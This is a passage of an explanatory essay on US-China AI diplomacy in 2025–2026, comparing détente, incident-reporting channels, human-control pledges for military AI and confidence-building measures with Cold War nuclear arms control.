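Boudreaux and colleagues trace the Non-Proliferation Treaty to mutual vulnerability and a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. For AI, the shared interest may be easier to find than the vulnerability. The 1968 treaty mainly restricted countries other than the superpowers, and the United States and China could likewise both want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals while still competing with each other. Ferguson reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has described the "ultimate threat" as somebody using AI to create something ten times worse than Covid.

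Ferguson wants the United States and China to pursue détente, an easing of tension between rivals who remain rivals. They would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading. American companies would also have to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He thinks China has a reason to negotiate now because it fears an American attack. He argues that the United States should want détente partly because it already spends more on interest payments than on defence and cannot afford an unlimited arms race.

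He admits that the first Cold War went differently, because Soviet leaders would not discuss limits on their weapons until they had caught up. If Chinese leaders think the same way, they will suspect that any early agreement is meant to keep them behind, which was the Soviet complaint about the Baruch Plan.

China has, however, been asking for talks. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan for governing AI worldwide and proposed a new international body, according to NIPP, an American defence research institute. This fits Ferguson's view that the weaker side has an interest in negotiating. But proposing a forum commits China to little and doesn't show that it would let foreign inspectors examine its chips.

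The leading country may be the greater obstacle. Daley argues that monitoring appeals to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that expects to win for good has no reason to warn its rival. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If the American government believes its lead will last, it will not accept limits just because inspection technology improves.

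### From nuclear launch to a warning channel

American and Chinese leaders have made the most progress on the narrow question of nuclear launch. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not provide for inspection, and it is hard to see how inspectors could check such a promise.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement, which calls this a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and the Chinese one, which calls it an AI dialogue. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American name does not mean that the two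 governments have agreed on anything about systems more capable than people.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as limited to major operations. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention an agreement about military decisions.

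Even a clear promise to keep humans involved could be met by an officer who approves a computer's recommendation within seconds. Stanislav Petrov was useful in 1983 because he had reasons of his own to doubt the computer and was willing to act on them.

The rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. On the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

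### Lonergan's smaller steps

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures rather than as arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and make an accidental conflict less likely. The agreement does not slow either country's AI development or change which of them is ahead, and it has no way to verify or enforce compliance. Fujimoto and Benz also think it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime.

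These steps require much less agreement than a treaty. Two governments that disagree about superintelligence can still both want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The 1963 hotline served a similar purpose, and Washington and Moscow set it up while still arguing about inspections.

A government using the AI channel may have to admit to a failure that its rival has not noticed, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew they were in a crisis and needed a faster way to talk. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's false alarm secret until the 1990s, and companies also have commercial reasons to stay quiet. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It was also unclear how serious an incident had to be to require an alert. For example, it is unclear whether the United States would have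 had to tell China about the Hugging Face break-in.

Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety, which Hatz reviews, suggests that this will be difficult. Simple safety advice is easy to share, but sharing more complex technology requires close contact between experts, who may reveal sensitive information as they explain it. The exchange may therefore be limited to general principles until the two governments trust each other more.

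A binding treaty would also need domestic laws. In Daley's example, national law would require laboratories and data-centre operators to keep the records the other country wanted to see. Congress has passed none of the bills that would give the American government comparable powers over frontier AI. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. Domestic rules could make a later treaty easier, because a government that already inspects its own companies would have less to build before it could prove its compliance to a rival.
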